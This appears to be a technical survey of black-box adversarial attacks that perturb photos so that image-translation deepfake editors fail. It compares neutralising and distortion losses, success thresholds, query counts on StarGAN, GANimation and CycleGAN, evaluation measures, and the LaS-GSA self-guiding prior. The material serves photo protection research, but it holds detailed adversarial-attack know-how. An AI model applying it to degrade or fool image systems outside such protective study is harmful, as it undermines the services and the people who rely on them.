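*Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) replaces the class score with a distance L between the editor's output and a target image r, and the change of label with a success threshold τ, the value of L at which the attack stops. The attacker computes L locally, so it requires no queries beyond the one that produced the output.

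The simplest choice of L is the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding values in the two pictures. Dividing it by the number of values gives the mean squared error, which allows the same threshold for pictures of any size.

The threshold also creates an artificial boundary, so an attacker could in principle run the boundary attack on an editor. A distortion attack could probably start from an image of random noise. A neutralising attack would have to start from an image that the editor turns into the original photo, and the attacker has no obvious way to find one. Both attacks would also discard information, since they would record only whether L had passed τ and ignore by how much.

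### Neutralising and distortion

In a neutralising attack, the target r is the original photo x:

minimise L(G(x + η), x), subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

The attack succeeds when L falls to τ or below. In a distortion attack, the attacker pushes the output away from what the editor would normally return:

maximise L(G(x + η), G(x)), subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

This attack succeeds when L rises to τ or above. It takes one extra query at the start to obtain G(x).

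Other targets are possible. PhotoGuard, a white-box method that Nasery and colleagues describe, pulls a diffusion editor's output towards any picture the owner chooses, such as an all-black one. Ruiz and colleagues compared several aims in white-box tests on StarGAN, using the iterative gradient attack. The table gives the average distance between the spoiled output and the normal one.

| Aim of the attack | Distance from normal output |
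|---|---|
| Towards a black image | 0.335 |
| Towards random noise | 0.532 |
| Towards a white image | 0.694 |
| Away from the input x | 1.444 |
| Away from the normal output G(x) | 1.574 |

Moving away from the input works almost as well as moving away from the normal output, and it saves the extra query.

The best argument for neutralising comes from Yeh and colleagues, who object that a distortion attack may miss the harmful part of the image. Their example is DeepNude, a program that produced naked pictures from photos of clothed people. If the distortion falls in the background, whoever made the picture can crop it out and keep the naked body. A neutralising attack makes the program return the clothed photo. The objection applies to any distance that counts all pixels equally, because the attack can then reach τ by changing whichever part of the output is easiest to disturb.

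Distortion may be useful even when it only partly succeeds. Ruiz and colleagues count a disruption as successful if an observer notices that someone has altered the image and therefore distrusts it. A neutralising attack that only partly succeeds, by contrast, leaves a weaker edit that may still look real. For example, when Yeh and colleagues tested attacks on an editor that turns black hair blond, the less effective ones left the hair brown.

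A distortion attack succeeds if it spoils the output enough, while a neutralising attack has to make the output match the original photo. However, many edits leave most of the photo unchanged, so the output is already close to that target. Which attack is easier depends on the editing model. In 2023, Ruiz and colleagues used neutralising on GANimation and distortion on StarGAN because those worked better on the respective networks. GANimation has a mask that can copy the original photo, which probably explains part of the difference.

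If the editor takes an instruction c, neutralising has a further advantage because its target is x for every instruction, while a distortion attack needs a separate normal output G(x, c) for each. To protect a photo against several edits, the attacker can add up the losses for each edit, as Ruiz and colleagues did with white-box access. Without gradients, each evaluation of that sum takes one query per instruction, or five for the five attributes in their StarGAN tests. Switching to a new instruction at every step uses fewer queries, but SimBA and Square Attack would then have to query the current image again under the new instruction before comparing losses.

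### One step on a three-pixel editor

Suppose a greyscale photo has three pixels and the editor brightens the first by 0.3, so that G(x) = x + (0.3, 0, 0). The attacker runs SimBA with a step of 0.1 and squared distance as the loss, and randomly selects the first pixel.

| Change to the first pixel | Neutralising loss | Distortion loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
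| −0.1 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.1² = 0.01 |

In the neutralising attack, adding 0.1 makes the loss worse, so SimBA tries subtracting and keeps that change. In the distortion attack, either sign raises the loss from 0 to 0.01, so SimBA keeps the first one it tries, and the result doesn't show which is better.

Changing the second or third pixel in either direction adds 0.01 to the neutralising loss, so neither pixel is useful for neutralising. For distortion, both are as good as the first. Changing only these two pixels raises the distortion loss to 0.02, but the editor still brightens the first pixel by the full 0.3. Yeh and colleagues warn about this failure.

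SimBA uses each direction only once, so in this example, with a step of 0.1, the neutralising loss can't fall below 0.04. If τ were 0.01, the attack would fail no matter how many queries it made.

This editor is unrealistic because it carries each input change through to the output at its original size, so cancelling the edit takes a perturbation as large as the edit itself. Real editors greatly amplify some small changes. In the white-box tests on StarGAN, perturbations of at most 0.05 per value changed the output by roughly 1.2 per value.

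### Why the distortion gradient starts at zero

The distortion loss is zero for the unaltered photo and never negative, so the photo is at a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction.

The same result follows from the Jacobian J, the matrix that says how each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. A small perturbation η changes the output by about Jη, so the distortion loss is about ‖Jη‖² and its gradient is about

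2JᵀJη,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. At η = 0 this gradient is zero. For the neutralising loss, Yeh and colleagues derive the gradient

2Jᵀ(G(x + η) − x),

which at the start is 2Jᵀ(G(x) − x). This is normally not zero, because the editor has changed the photo. In the three-pixel example, it is (0.6, 0, 0), so the first pixel is the only one worth changing.

A zero gradient is a problem for attacks that estimate gradients from pairs of queries, such as NES and Bandits-TD. They compare the loss at x + σu with the loss at x − σu, and for a distortion attack the two are almost equal at the start. In the three-pixel example they are exactly equal for every u, so the attacker would learn nothing from the 50 queries of an NES step. On a real editor the two losses differ slightly, but the difference gives little information about which direction is best. If the attack rescales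 its estimate to a fixed length, it takes a full step in a nearly arbitrary direction.

Even an arbitrary step solves the problem, because the gradient is no longer zero once the image has moved. The attacker can also begin with a small random perturbation, as projected gradient descent does, or with the loss that moves away from x, which has a usable gradient from the start. NES succeeded on almost every picture in the StarGAN distortion tests despite the zero gradient at the start.

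White-box attacks face the same problem. Ruiz and colleagues report that a single gradient step away from the normal output distorted StarGAN's images by 0.335, which would be impossible if the gradient were exactly zero. A tiny random start, or rounding differences between two runs of the network, would explain the result, because the method uses only the signs of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-size step.

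After the first step, a distortion attack that follows the gradient keeps multiplying the perturbation by JᵀJ, which strengthens the patterns that the editor amplifies most. For small perturbations, a distortion attack therefore searches for the pattern the editor is most sensitive to, regardless of how it affects the edit.

Local search has no trouble at the start. Square Attack's first query already uses the full budget, so it never evaluates the loss near the minimum. SimBA accepts the first direction to which the editor reacts at all. As long as the output changes by about Jη, SimBA also never has to skip a direction in a distortion attack. If the current perturbation is η and the next step is s, the losses for the two signs average

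½(‖J(η + s)‖² + ‖J(η − s)‖²) = ‖Jη‖² + ‖Js‖²,

which is at least the current loss ‖Jη‖², so at least one sign raises the loss unless the editor ignores s completely. But SimBA keeps the first sign that helps, even if the other would help far more.

### The adapted attacks

Ruiz and colleagues adapted NES, Bandits-TD and SimBA in 2020 and added Square Attack in 2023. They mark the new versions with the prefix IT-, for image translation. Each keeps the original attack's search method but replaces the classification loss with L(G(x + η), r).

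IT-NES, IT-Bandits-TD and IT-Square keep the settings from the original papers, while IT-SimBA doubles the step size from 0.2 to 0.4. IT-NES and IT-Bandits-TD move the image against the estimated gradient in a neutralising attack and along it in a distortion attack. IT-SimBA and IT-Square keep a change if it lowers L in a neutralising attack or raises L in a distortion attack.

Anyone implementing IT-SimBA from the 2020 pseudocode has to correct it first. The loop runs only while the loss is below τ, which suits a distortion attack, but it accepts a step only if the loss falls, which suits a neutralising attack. With the pseudocode as printed, a neutralising attack would normally stop before its first step, and a distortion attack would never accept a step.

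Bandits-TD adapts less well than the others. It relies on successive gradients being similar, and Ruiz and colleagues believe this fails on StarGAN. When they varied the strength of a white-box attack, the output changed seemingly at random, and the loss of IT-Bandits-TD fluctuated instead of rising steadily. The distortion loss may add to the problem. Its gradient depends on η, so it can change direction sharply during the first steps, while the perturbation is still small.

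All four attacks reduce the returned picture to a single number, although the full picture contains information that could guide the search.

### Setting the threshold

The attack stops when the loss reaches τ or the query budget runs out. Ruiz and colleagues used τ = 0.005 to neutralise GANimation, a level at which they say the edit becomes unnoticeable, and τ = 0.05 to visibly distort StarGAN's output. Query counts depend heavily on τ. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 on GANimation cut IT-SimBA's average from 551 queries to 186.

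Baek and colleagues treat the 0.05 threshold as a mean squared error. Mean squared error cannot exceed 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the distances above 1 on StarGAN mean the values probably ran from −1 to 1. On that scale, an error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical difference of about 11 percent of the full brightness range, and 0.005 to about 3.5 percent. The wider range may also explain why IT-SimBA's step is doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, since doubling keeps the step at one fifth of the range.

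A fixed threshold for neutralising does not account for the strength of the original edit. In the 2020 white-box tests, GANimation's normal output was 0.0215 away from its input on average. For an edit of that size, an attack must remove 77 percent of the distance to reach a threshold of 0.005. But an edit that changes the photo by only 0.004 would count as neutralised before the attack began. Ruiz and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing expressions that clearly change the face.

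Yeh and colleagues instead measure progress relative to the original edit:

score = 100 · (1 − ‖G(x + η) − x‖² / ‖G(x) − x‖²).

The score is 0 if the perturbation has no effect and 100 if the output equals the original photo. In the three-pixel example, the first successful step lowers the squared distance from 0.09 to 0.04, for a score of 56. Computing the score takes the same extra query as a distortion attack, to get G(x).

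They count a score above 75 as a success, a threshold based on 50 people's judgments of 100 samples. This is more lenient than it sounds because the formula squares the distances, so a score of 75 leaves a quarter of the squared distance, or half of the actual distance. At that score, the three-pixel editor would still brighten the first pixel by 0.15 instead of 0.3.

### Which measure shows that an edit has failed?

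A white-box attack needs a differentiable loss because it computes the gradient through both L and the editor. The query-based searches need only the value of L, so the attacker can use any program that compares pictures, including a face-recognition system whose inner workings are unknown. The value must change gradually, though, because a yes-or-no answer would guide these searches no better than a classifier's label without scores.

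Baek and colleagues sort the measures used in research on protecting faces into four groups:

- Pixel measures, such as the mean squared error.
- Perceptual measures, such as LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two pictures. It matches human judgments of similarity well.
- Identity measures, which use a face-recognition network to estimate whether two pictures show the same person.
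- Quality measures, such as BRISQUE, which looks for artefacts in a single picture.

They found that pixel and perceptual measures often disagree with identity measures. One of their identity measures, CIDR, compares how far the face has moved from the original with and without the perturbation. If D is the distance between two faces according to the recognition network, then

CIDR = 1 − D(x, G(x)) / D(x, G(x + η)),

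with negative values set to zero. If the edit alone moves the face by 0.3 and the perturbation increases this to 0.6, CIDR is 0.5.

The clearest disagreement is on DiffAE, a diffusion-based facial attribute editor. Latent Attack is a white-box method that disturbs the editor's encoder, and NullSwap changes the features that software uses to recognise a face.

| Method | Mean squared error | LPIPS | CIDR |
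|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Attack | 0.0619 | 0.4598 | 0.0117 |
| NullSwap | 0.0053 | 0.0353 | 0.5028 |

Latent Attack succeeded on 78 percent of the pictures by the 0.05 threshold, yet it hardly affected the person's identity. NullSwap barely changed the output's pixels but roughly doubled the identity distance. Latent Attack also scored highly on a simpler identity measure, which compares the spoiled output with the normal output rather than with the original photo, but Baek and colleagues attribute that score mainly to artefacts in the background.

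These measures can also give the wrong result for a neutralising attack. If the attack is perfect, the output is the original photo, so the face has not moved and CIDR is zero. The output's distance from the normal edit is then the size of the edit, which averages 0.0215 for GANimation, below the distortion threshold of 0.05. The attack would therefore fail by both measures even though it removed the edit.

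Measuring only the part of the picture that the edit changes would answer the objection about the background. Baek and colleagues list a masked success rate for this purpose, but their formula averages the squared difference between two outputs over only the pixels where they differ by more than 0.5. That average is always above 0.25, so a single strongly altered pixel anywhere would pass the threshold of 0.05. An attacker can avoid this problem by instead selecting the pixels where G(x) differs clearly from x.

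When an editor takes written instructions, even a large change in the right place may not mean that the edit failed. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, point out that an instruction has many valid results and that diffusion models return different ones at random. They asked an editor to "make her a witch". The unprotected photo came back with heavy make-up, while photos protected by two white-box methods came back with features such as a pointed hat. Measured against the unprotected result, one protected result had almost five times the mean squared error of the other, but both carried out the instruction.

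CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, was not reliable either. In one example, the description included a crown, but CLIP gave the unedited photo a higher score than an edited version in which the person wore one.

Dong and colleagues therefore count a protection as successful if the output does not follow the instruction or is too damaged to use. They use vision-language models to judge both conditions, and call the percentage of successes the Immunization Success Rate. *SPIN* (2026) uses two such models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, and counts a success only if each model finds that at least one condition is met. The conditions can differ, so a photo counts as protected if one model rates the edit as wrong and the other rates the quality as unusable.

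This measure suits both kinds of attack, since a neutralised output does not carry out the instruction and a badly distorted one is unusable. But it gives only a yes or no, so an attacker could search with a gradual loss such as LPIPS and use the two models only to decide when to stop. A refusal by a commercial service, which Nasery and colleagues try to provoke, is also a yes-or-no result. When the service refuses, it returns no picture from which to compute L, and the pictures it returned earlier need not show that a refusal was getting closer.

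The choice of measure also depends on what the photo's owner fears. Suppose an editing model undresses the person in a photo but gives the body a stranger's face. The protection fails by the Immunization Success Rate, because the model carried out the instruction cleanly, but succeeds by an identity measure. An owner who mainly wants not to be recognised might also consider it a success.

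## How many queries do the adapted attacks need?

On two face editors, the most efficient adapted attacks need about 450 to 550 queries on average for one photo and one edit. On three editors built with CycleGAN, similar attacks usually needed tens of thousands of queries and often failed. Different ways of counting explain part of this gap, but the editor and the edit also matter.

### Results on GANimation and StarGAN

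Ruiz and colleagues used celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. On GANimation they ran 3,000 neutralising attacks, combining 1,000 photos with three pronounced expressions (a smile with closed eyes, a smile with open eyes, and eyebrows raised in surprise). On StarGAN they ran 1,000 distortion attacks, combining 200 photos with five attributes (black hair, blond hair, brown hair, female and old). Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries and stopped early if the loss reached 0.005 on GANimation or 0.05 on StarGAN.

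Their averages appear to cover only successful attacks, so the last column of the table adds the queries used by failed attacks, assuming each exhausted its budget.

| Editor | Attack | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANimation | IT-NES | 598 | 1.82 | 98.8% | 720 |
| GANimation | IT-Bandits-TD | 855 | 4.38 | 96.3% | 1,240 |
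| GANimation | IT-SimBA | 551 | 4.87 | 97.9% | 770 |
| GANimation | IT-Square | 531 | 5.00 | 98.8% | 650 |
| StarGAN | IT-NES | 1,001 | 2.90 | 99.8% | 1,020 |
| StarGAN | IT-Bandits-TD | 4,901 | 4.99 | 52.2% | 14,060 |
| StarGAN | IT-SimBA | 444 | 5.93 | 100% | 440 |
| StarGAN | IT-Square | 3,856 | 5.00 | 98.7% | 3,990 |

The choice of attack makes little difference to the number of queries on GANimation. IT-Square needs slightly fewer than the others, and IT-SimBA needs fewer than IT-NES on successful attempts but more when failed attempts are included. The choice matters more on StarGAN, where IT-Bandits-TD needs eleven times as many queries as IT-SimBA even when it succeeds, and it fails on almost half of the attempts.

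These numbers are not far from those for classifiers. SimBA averaged 1,665 queries on ImageNet photos, which contain about three times as many values as StarGAN's 128 by 128 pixel images. Not every editor is harder to attack than a classifier, at least if the attacker only needs to cause visible distortion, although Yeh and colleagues argue that editors are harder because the attacker has to change a whole picture instead of a label.

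Each query count is for one edit that the attacker knows in advance. Protecting a photo against all five StarGAN attributes at once would take IT-SimBA about 2,200 queries, even if the search needed no extra steps.

### What the norms say about the search

The four attacks did not all have the same L2 budget. IT-Square's average norm was 5.00 on both editors, and Square Attack always uses its full budget, so IT-Square's budget was evidently 5. IT-SimBA's norm averaged 5.93 on StarGAN, which exceeds that budget.

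The norms also give a rough estimate of how many steps IT-SimBA accepted. Its steps are orthogonal and 0.4 long, so each accepted step adds 0.16 to the squared norm. On GANimation, the average norm of 4.87 corresponds to 4.87² / 0.16, or about 148 accepted steps in 551 queries. On StarGAN, 5.93 corresponds to about 220 accepted steps in 444 queries. Each accepted step took about 3.7 queries on GANimation and 2.0 on StarGAN.

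An accepted direction takes one or two queries, and a skipped one always takes two. If both signs are equally likely to work, IT-SimBA accepted about 80 percent of the directions it tried on StarGAN and slightly under half on GANimation. This fits the earlier three-pixel example, where every change helped a distortion attack but only darkening the edited pixel helped a neutralising attack.

These estimates are probably somewhat low. Squaring an average norm gives too few steps when the norms vary between photos, and a pixel already nearly black or white can't take a full step. Failed attacks could raise the GANimation estimate if the average includes their norms.

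Even so, the estimates show how much IT-SimBA gained from having no cap. An L2 budget of 5 allows 156 full steps, but the average StarGAN attack took 220. IT-SimBA would therefore probably have failed on many of the photos under IT-Square's budget.

IT-NES is the better choice for an owner who wants the faintest perturbation. On StarGAN, it reached the same threshold as IT-SimBA with half the perturbation norm, but took more than twice as many queries.

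### Why two attacks struggle on StarGAN

Ruiz and colleagues blame the time prior for the poor results of IT-Bandits-TD. That can't explain the results of IT-Square, which has no such prior and still needed almost nine times as many queries as IT-SimBA. Both IT-Bandits-TD and IT-Square change patches of neighbouring pixels together, because image classifiers tend to react to patches. IT-SimBA changes single pixels, and IT-NES adds independent noise to every pixel. StarGAN may be more sensitive to fine detail than to patches, which would explain why both patch-based attacks did poorly.

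A simple test would be to run IT-Bandits-TD without its tiles, or IT-SimBA with low-frequency waves instead of pixels. IT-Square, which uses patches, needed the fewest queries on GANimation, so patches are not a disadvantage on every editor.

### How the threshold changes the cost

The 2020 preprint by Ruiz and colleagues also gives results for easier thresholds, which are higher for neutralising attacks and lower for distortion attacks. The table gives the average number of queries.

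| Attack | GANimation, τ = 0.01 | GANimation, τ = 0.005 | StarGAN, τ = 0.025 | StarGAN, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-NES | 226 | 598 | 633 | 1,001 |
| IT-Bandits-TD | 254 | 855 | 3,229 | 4,901 |
| IT-SimBA | 186 | 551 | 232 | 444 |

Halving the threshold on GANimation from 0.01 to 0.005 roughly triples the number of queries. If the attack starts from 0.0215, the average distance Ruiz and colleagues measured in their white-box tests, IT-SimBA needs 186 queries to reduce the distance by the first 0.0115 and another 365 to reduce it by the next 0.005, so progress slows as the distance shrinks. How much it slows is uncertain, because the later study used more pronounced expressions, whose starting distance was probably larger.

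On StarGAN, doubling the distortion threshold slightly less than doubles IT-SimBA's average query count, from 232 to 444. The perturbation's squared norm grows by a factor of 1.8, so each accepted step adds about the same amount of distortion as the one before.

The choice of threshold can therefore matter more than the choice of attack. On GANimation, IT-Bandits-TD at the easier threshold needs fewer than half as many queries as IT-Square at the harder one. Ruiz and colleagues observed that, even at the harder threshold, IT-SimBA and IT-Square were less successful at cancelling very pronounced smiles.

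### Results on CycleGAN

Yeh and colleagues tested neutralising attacks on three CycleGAN editors. One turns black hair blond, one adds glasses, and one turns blue shirts red. They used 100 photos per editor, allowed 100,000 queries per photo, and limited the perturbation to 0.1 in the L∞ norm. An attack succeeded if it reduced the squared distance between the edited picture and the original by more than 75 percent.

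The published query averages cover all 100 photos, including failures. They are consistent with counting each failure as 100,000 queries, so we can calculate the average for successful attacks alone. Each cell below gives the success rate, the published average and this recalculated average.

| Attack | Black to blond hair | Adding glasses | Blue to red shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 0% | 10% / 90,019 / 190 | 0% |
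| Square Attack | 23% / 87,196 / 44,300 | 40% / 60,194 / 490 | 25% / 80,778 / 23,100 |
| RGF | 71% / 53,237 / 34,100 | 88% / 58,049 / 52,300 | 23% / 85,969 / 39,000 |
| Prior-RGF | 69% / 51,330 / 29,500 | 78% / 81,580 / 76,400 | 23% / 80,463 / 15,100 |

On average, Bandits removed only 2 percent of the squared distance on hair and 5 percent on shirts. RGF, which uses plain random directions, did much better than Square Attack on hair and glasses. The attacks that change patches also did worst on StarGAN.

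The surrogate in Prior-RGF did not help, although it had the same architecture as the target. Prior-RGF did no better than RGF on hair and shirts and seemingly worse on glasses, whereas on ImageNet classifiers a surrogate had cut queries by almost half or more. Yeh and colleagues suggest that gradients transfer poorly between editors because an editor has far more outputs than a classifier. A simpler possibility is that the surrogates were poor copies, since Yeh and colleagues trained them on only 100 images.

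At one query per second, RGF's average successful attack on the hair editor would take more than nine hours, compared with about nine minutes for IT-SimBA on GANimation. Ruiz and colleagues argue that attacks needing tens of thousands of queries can take days to run on a hundred photos, and that a website could detect and throttle them.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most extreme differences between the averages come from how failed attacks are counted. Square Attack's successes on the glasses editor took about 490 queries each, close to IT-Square's 531 on GANimation. The published average is 60,194 only because it includes 60 failures at 100,000 queries each. The counting method doesn't explain why 60 percent of the attacks failed in the glasses study and about 1 percent in the GANimation study.

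The query budget can't explain the failures either, because Yeh and colleagues allowed ten times as many queries. With a budget of 10,000, Square Attack would still have succeeded on at least 39 of the 100 glasses photos, since its 40 successes took only about 19,400 queries in total. RGF would have done much worse than its published rates, because its successes on hair and glasses took so many queries that at most about half of the photos could have succeeded within 10,000. The larger budget therefore makes the gap between the studies look smaller than it is.

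The success criteria are about equally strict for an average edit. On GANimation, meeting a threshold of 0.005 means removing 77 percent of the average distance, while Yeh and colleagues require 75 percent. If the pronounced expressions in the later study started further from the original, its criterion was stricter.

The perturbation limits differ more. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows a total L2 norm of about 22 on a 128 by 128 pixel image, far more than the 1.82 that IT-NES needed on GANimation. RGF's failures are therefore unlikely to be due to too small a budget.

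The L∞ limit creates a problem for Square Attack, which shifts nearly every value by the full 0.1. An editor that preserves most of the photo will also preserve much of that shift, and Yeh and colleagues did see vertical stripes in the outputs. In a neutralising attack, the preserved shift counts as error. If all of it reached the output, it would add 0.1² = 0.01 to the mean squared error. The attack could then succeed only if the edit itself had a mean squared error above 0.04, a typical change of a fifth of the brightness range. The L2 version avoids this problem because a norm of 5 spread over a 128 by 128 pixel image adds only about 0.0005, a tenth of the GANimation threshold.

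The remaining possible explanations are the editing model and the edit itself. GANimation's mask makes it easy to return the original photo, whereas CycleGAN has no such mask and must reproduce the photo through its ordinary layers. But CycleGAN is not robust in general. In white-box tests by Ruiz and colleagues, twenty gradient steps distorted every CycleGAN output but only 35 percent of GANimation's, so CycleGAN seems hard to neutralise rather than hard to affect.

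One attack, LaS-GSA, appears in both studies. Yeh and colleagues designed it for editors, and it took about 33,000 queries per success on the hair editor but 3,767 on GANimation. This also suggests that GANimation is easier to neutralise.

The results vary widely among the three CycleGAN editors, so architecture can't be the whole explanation. With the same criterion and budgets, RGF succeeded on 88 percent of the glasses photos, 71 percent of the hair photos and 23 percent of the shirt photos. Glasses usually cover less of a portrait than hair or shirts do, so large edits may be harder to cancel. But the editors also had different training data, and Yeh and colleagues collected the shirt photos themselves through an image search.

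Ruiz and colleagues reported only distortion attacks on StarGAN, not neutralising attacks, which would help to separate the effect of GANimation's mask from that of the edit.

### Restoration networks

SimBA and Square Attack can also degrade the output of networks that repair photos. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested seven such networks in *Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration*. The networks repair pictures from under-display cameras (UDCs), which sit behind a phone's screen and produce blurred images with flare and false colours. All of the attacks were distortion attacks.

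Song and colleagues measured how much damage the attacks did, but not how many queries they needed. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better and a drop of 10 dB means the squared error is ten times as large. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack.

| Network | No attack | SimBA | Square Attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCNet | 35.2 | 20.6 | 25.0 | 30.2 |
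| UDCUNet | 27.4 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| DAGF | 25.0 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| BNUDC | 24.9 | 24.1 | 23.0 | 14.6 |
| SRUDC | 21.9 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| UFormer | 19.8 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.2 |
| DWFormer | 17.7 | 15.8 | 6.0 | 16.5 |

As with face editors, which attack works better depends on the network. SimBA did more damage on three networks and Square Attack on four. The damage ranged from less than 1 decibel on BNUDC to almost 15 on DISCNet, where SimBA increased the squared error nearly thirtyfold.

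Song and colleagues consider UFormer the most robust network overall, but it restores pictures poorly even without an attack, so it has less quality to lose. DISCNet lost far more quality under SimBA but still produced better pictures than UFormer.

PGD uses the model's gradient and SimBA doesn't, so PGD should do at least as much damage. But SimBA did far more damage to DISCNet, which suggests that the attacks did not have equal resources. Either PGD took too few steps or SimBA's perturbations were larger.

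DWFormer's collapse under Square Attack also calls for caution. Its PSNR of 5.985 and structural similarity score of 0.019 are exactly the figures that Song and colleagues report for SRUDC under a white-box attack. The figures could match because both networks returned completely black pictures, as DISCNet did under that white-box attack, or because of a copying error in the tables.

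## Can the output image guide the search?

The output image can guide the search if each input pixel mainly affects the output pixel in the same position. Yeh and colleagues relied on this assumption when they designed LaS-GSA (Limit-Aware Self-Guiding Gradient Sliding Attack). On the editor that turns black hair blond, LaS-GSA neutralised the edit for 85 of 100 photos, compared with 71 for RGF, which searches in plain random directions. LaS-GSA still used an average of 42,917 queries per photo.

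An ImageNet classifier returns at most 1,000 scores per query. An image editor that outputs 256-by-256 colour images returns 196,608 numbers per query, but the adapted attacks reduce them to a single loss value.

### What two queries reveal

Let a be the error image, G(x + η) − x, which is the difference between the current output and the original photo. The neutralising loss is the sum of its squared entries, a₁² + a₂² + …. If the attacker raises input value j slightly, output value i changes at the rate Jᵢⱼ, so the loss changes at the rate

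2(a₁J₁ⱼ + a₂J₂ⱼ + …).

Collecting these rates for every input value gives the neutralising gradient stated earlier, 2Jᵀa.

The attacker can compute a exactly from the photo and the current output, but does not know Jᵀ. Two queries reveal the product of J, without the swap of rows and columns, and any pattern v:

[G(x + η + δv) − G(x + η)] / δ ≈ Jv.

The attacker needs Jᵀa, which shows which inputs affect the outputs that are wrong. Jv instead shows which outputs change when the attacker adds v to the input.

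The slope of the loss along v is twice the dot product of a and Jv. RGF and IT-NES extract only this slope from the two images. The individual entries of Jv provide no further information about the gradient unless the attacker knows something about the structure of J.

### The self-guiding prior

Yeh and colleagues assume that J is almost diagonal, which means that changing an input pixel mostly changes the same pixel of the output. A diagonal matrix equals its transpose, so if J were exactly diagonal, Ja would equal Jᵀa and point along the gradient. The same is true for any symmetric J, such as the Jacobian of a blur that spreads every pixel evenly over its neighbours.

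Each round of LaS-GSA runs as follows:

1. Query the current image and subtract the original photo from the output to get a.
2. Scale a to length 1, add a tiny multiple δ of it to the current image, and query the result.
3. Subtract the first output from the second and divide by δ. The result points along Ja and is called the self-guiding prior.
4. Estimate how closely the prior matches the gradient, and draw random directions that lean towards it accordingly, as in Prior-RGF.
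5. Query along these directions and combine the answers into a gradient estimate.
6. Move the image against the estimate, clip it to the budget, and use up any step length that the clipping removed.

In the earlier three-pixel example, where the editor brightens the first pixel by 0.3, a and Ja are both (0.3, 0, 0). The gradient is (0.6, 0, 0), so the prior has the same direction as the gradient.

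The prior takes one extra query per round, plus a few to estimate its quality, and it replaces the surrogate model that Prior-RGF needs. Training a CycleGAN surrogate normally takes thousands of images, and Yeh and colleagues consider it morally questionable to build a second copy of an abusive editor.

They tested the assumption by changing a single pixel in one photo. The hair editor's output changed only in a few places near that pixel. They also compared the prior with the true gradient during a white-box attack on the same editor. The prior's cosine similarity to the true gradient was more than three times that of a surrogate model's gradient, but the surrogate was trained on only 100 images, which made it a weak baseline.

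The queries also require unusually precise access. Yeh and colleagues set δ to 0.001. In an image with 196,608 values, a pattern of that length changes a typical value by less than a thousandth of one brightness level, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase the change. A larger δ may work. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) uses the same two-query formula with δ = 1 to study the networks that remove noise in diffusion models, although it works on compressed images and does not test an attack.

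### What happens when an edit moves pixels

The assumption fails for a model that shifts the whole picture one pixel to the right. Suppose a row has five pixels and only the third output pixel is too bright, so a is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The third output pixel is a copy of the second input pixel, so the attacker has to darken the second pixel. The gradient shows this, because Jᵀ moves the error to the left:

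Jᵀa = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

The self-guiding prior moves it to the right instead:

Ja = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

Following the prior would darken the fourth pixel, which has no effect on the error. The cosine between the two vectors is zero.

A one-pixel shift does much less harm when the error covers a wide area. If the error is a uniform patch 20 pixels wide, J and Jᵀ move it to positions two pixels apart. The two copies overlap on 18 of the 20 columns, so their cosine is 0.9. A shift of 5 pixels lowers the cosine to 0.5, and a shift of 10 pixels lowers it to zero. The prior therefore fails when an edit moves content far relative to the width of the error.

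By this reasoning, the prior should suit edits that recolour a region in place, such as hair or a shirt. It is less likely to suit edits that open a mouth, raise eyebrows, turn a head or reshape a body. It may also fit poorly when the edit invents content. If a program like DeepNude matches the skin it paints to the person's face, the face affects the body in the output, but the clothes may not affect the face. To correct the body, the attacker might then have to change the face, while the prior shows only the effect of changing the clothed area. These are deductions from the algebra, as Yeh and colleagues measured the attack only on editors that recolour hair or shirts or add glasses.

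As in Prior-RGF, a poor prior costs only a few queries per round, because step 4 tests it against the target.

An attacker could also use local responses without replacing Jᵀ by J. If changing one pixel affects only outputs within a 16 by 16 window around it, the attacker could change one value in every 16 by 16 block at once and read each response from its own part of the output. Multiplying each response by the error at the same outputs and adding the products would give the gradient entry for that value, even if the editor shifts pixels slightly. Covering all 256 positions in a block in three colours would take 768 queries plus one for the unchanged image, compared with 196,608 for changing one value at a time. Yeh and colleagues did not try this, and the estimate would be less accurate if some effects reached beyond the window.

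### How symmetric real networks are

Researchers working on denoisers, which remove noise from photos, have independently measured how much J differs from Jᵀ. Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, divided the sum of the squared entries of J − Jᵀ by the sum of the squared entries of J. This ratio is 0 for a symmetric Jacobian and would be 2 for a one-pixel shift. *Net2Net* (2025) reports the same ratio for a newer network, DRUNet, and for several of the older methods.

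| Denoiser | Type | Reehorst and Schniter | *Net2Net* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRUNet | neural network | not tested | 0.0004 |
| DnCNN | neural network | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| TNRD | neural network | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| Non-local means | hand-designed | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| BM3D | hand-designed | 1.22 | 0.70 |
| Median filter | hand-designed | 1.50 | not tested |

The two studies used different images and noise levels, which may explain why their scores for non-local means and BM3D differ so much. In both studies, the neural networks are much closer to symmetric than the hand-designed methods.

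If the error image is random, the cosine between Ja and Jᵀa averages roughly 1 minus half the score, which is about 0.99 for DnCNN and 0.25 for the median filter. An attacker would therefore lose almost nothing by using J in place of Jᵀ on DnCNN.

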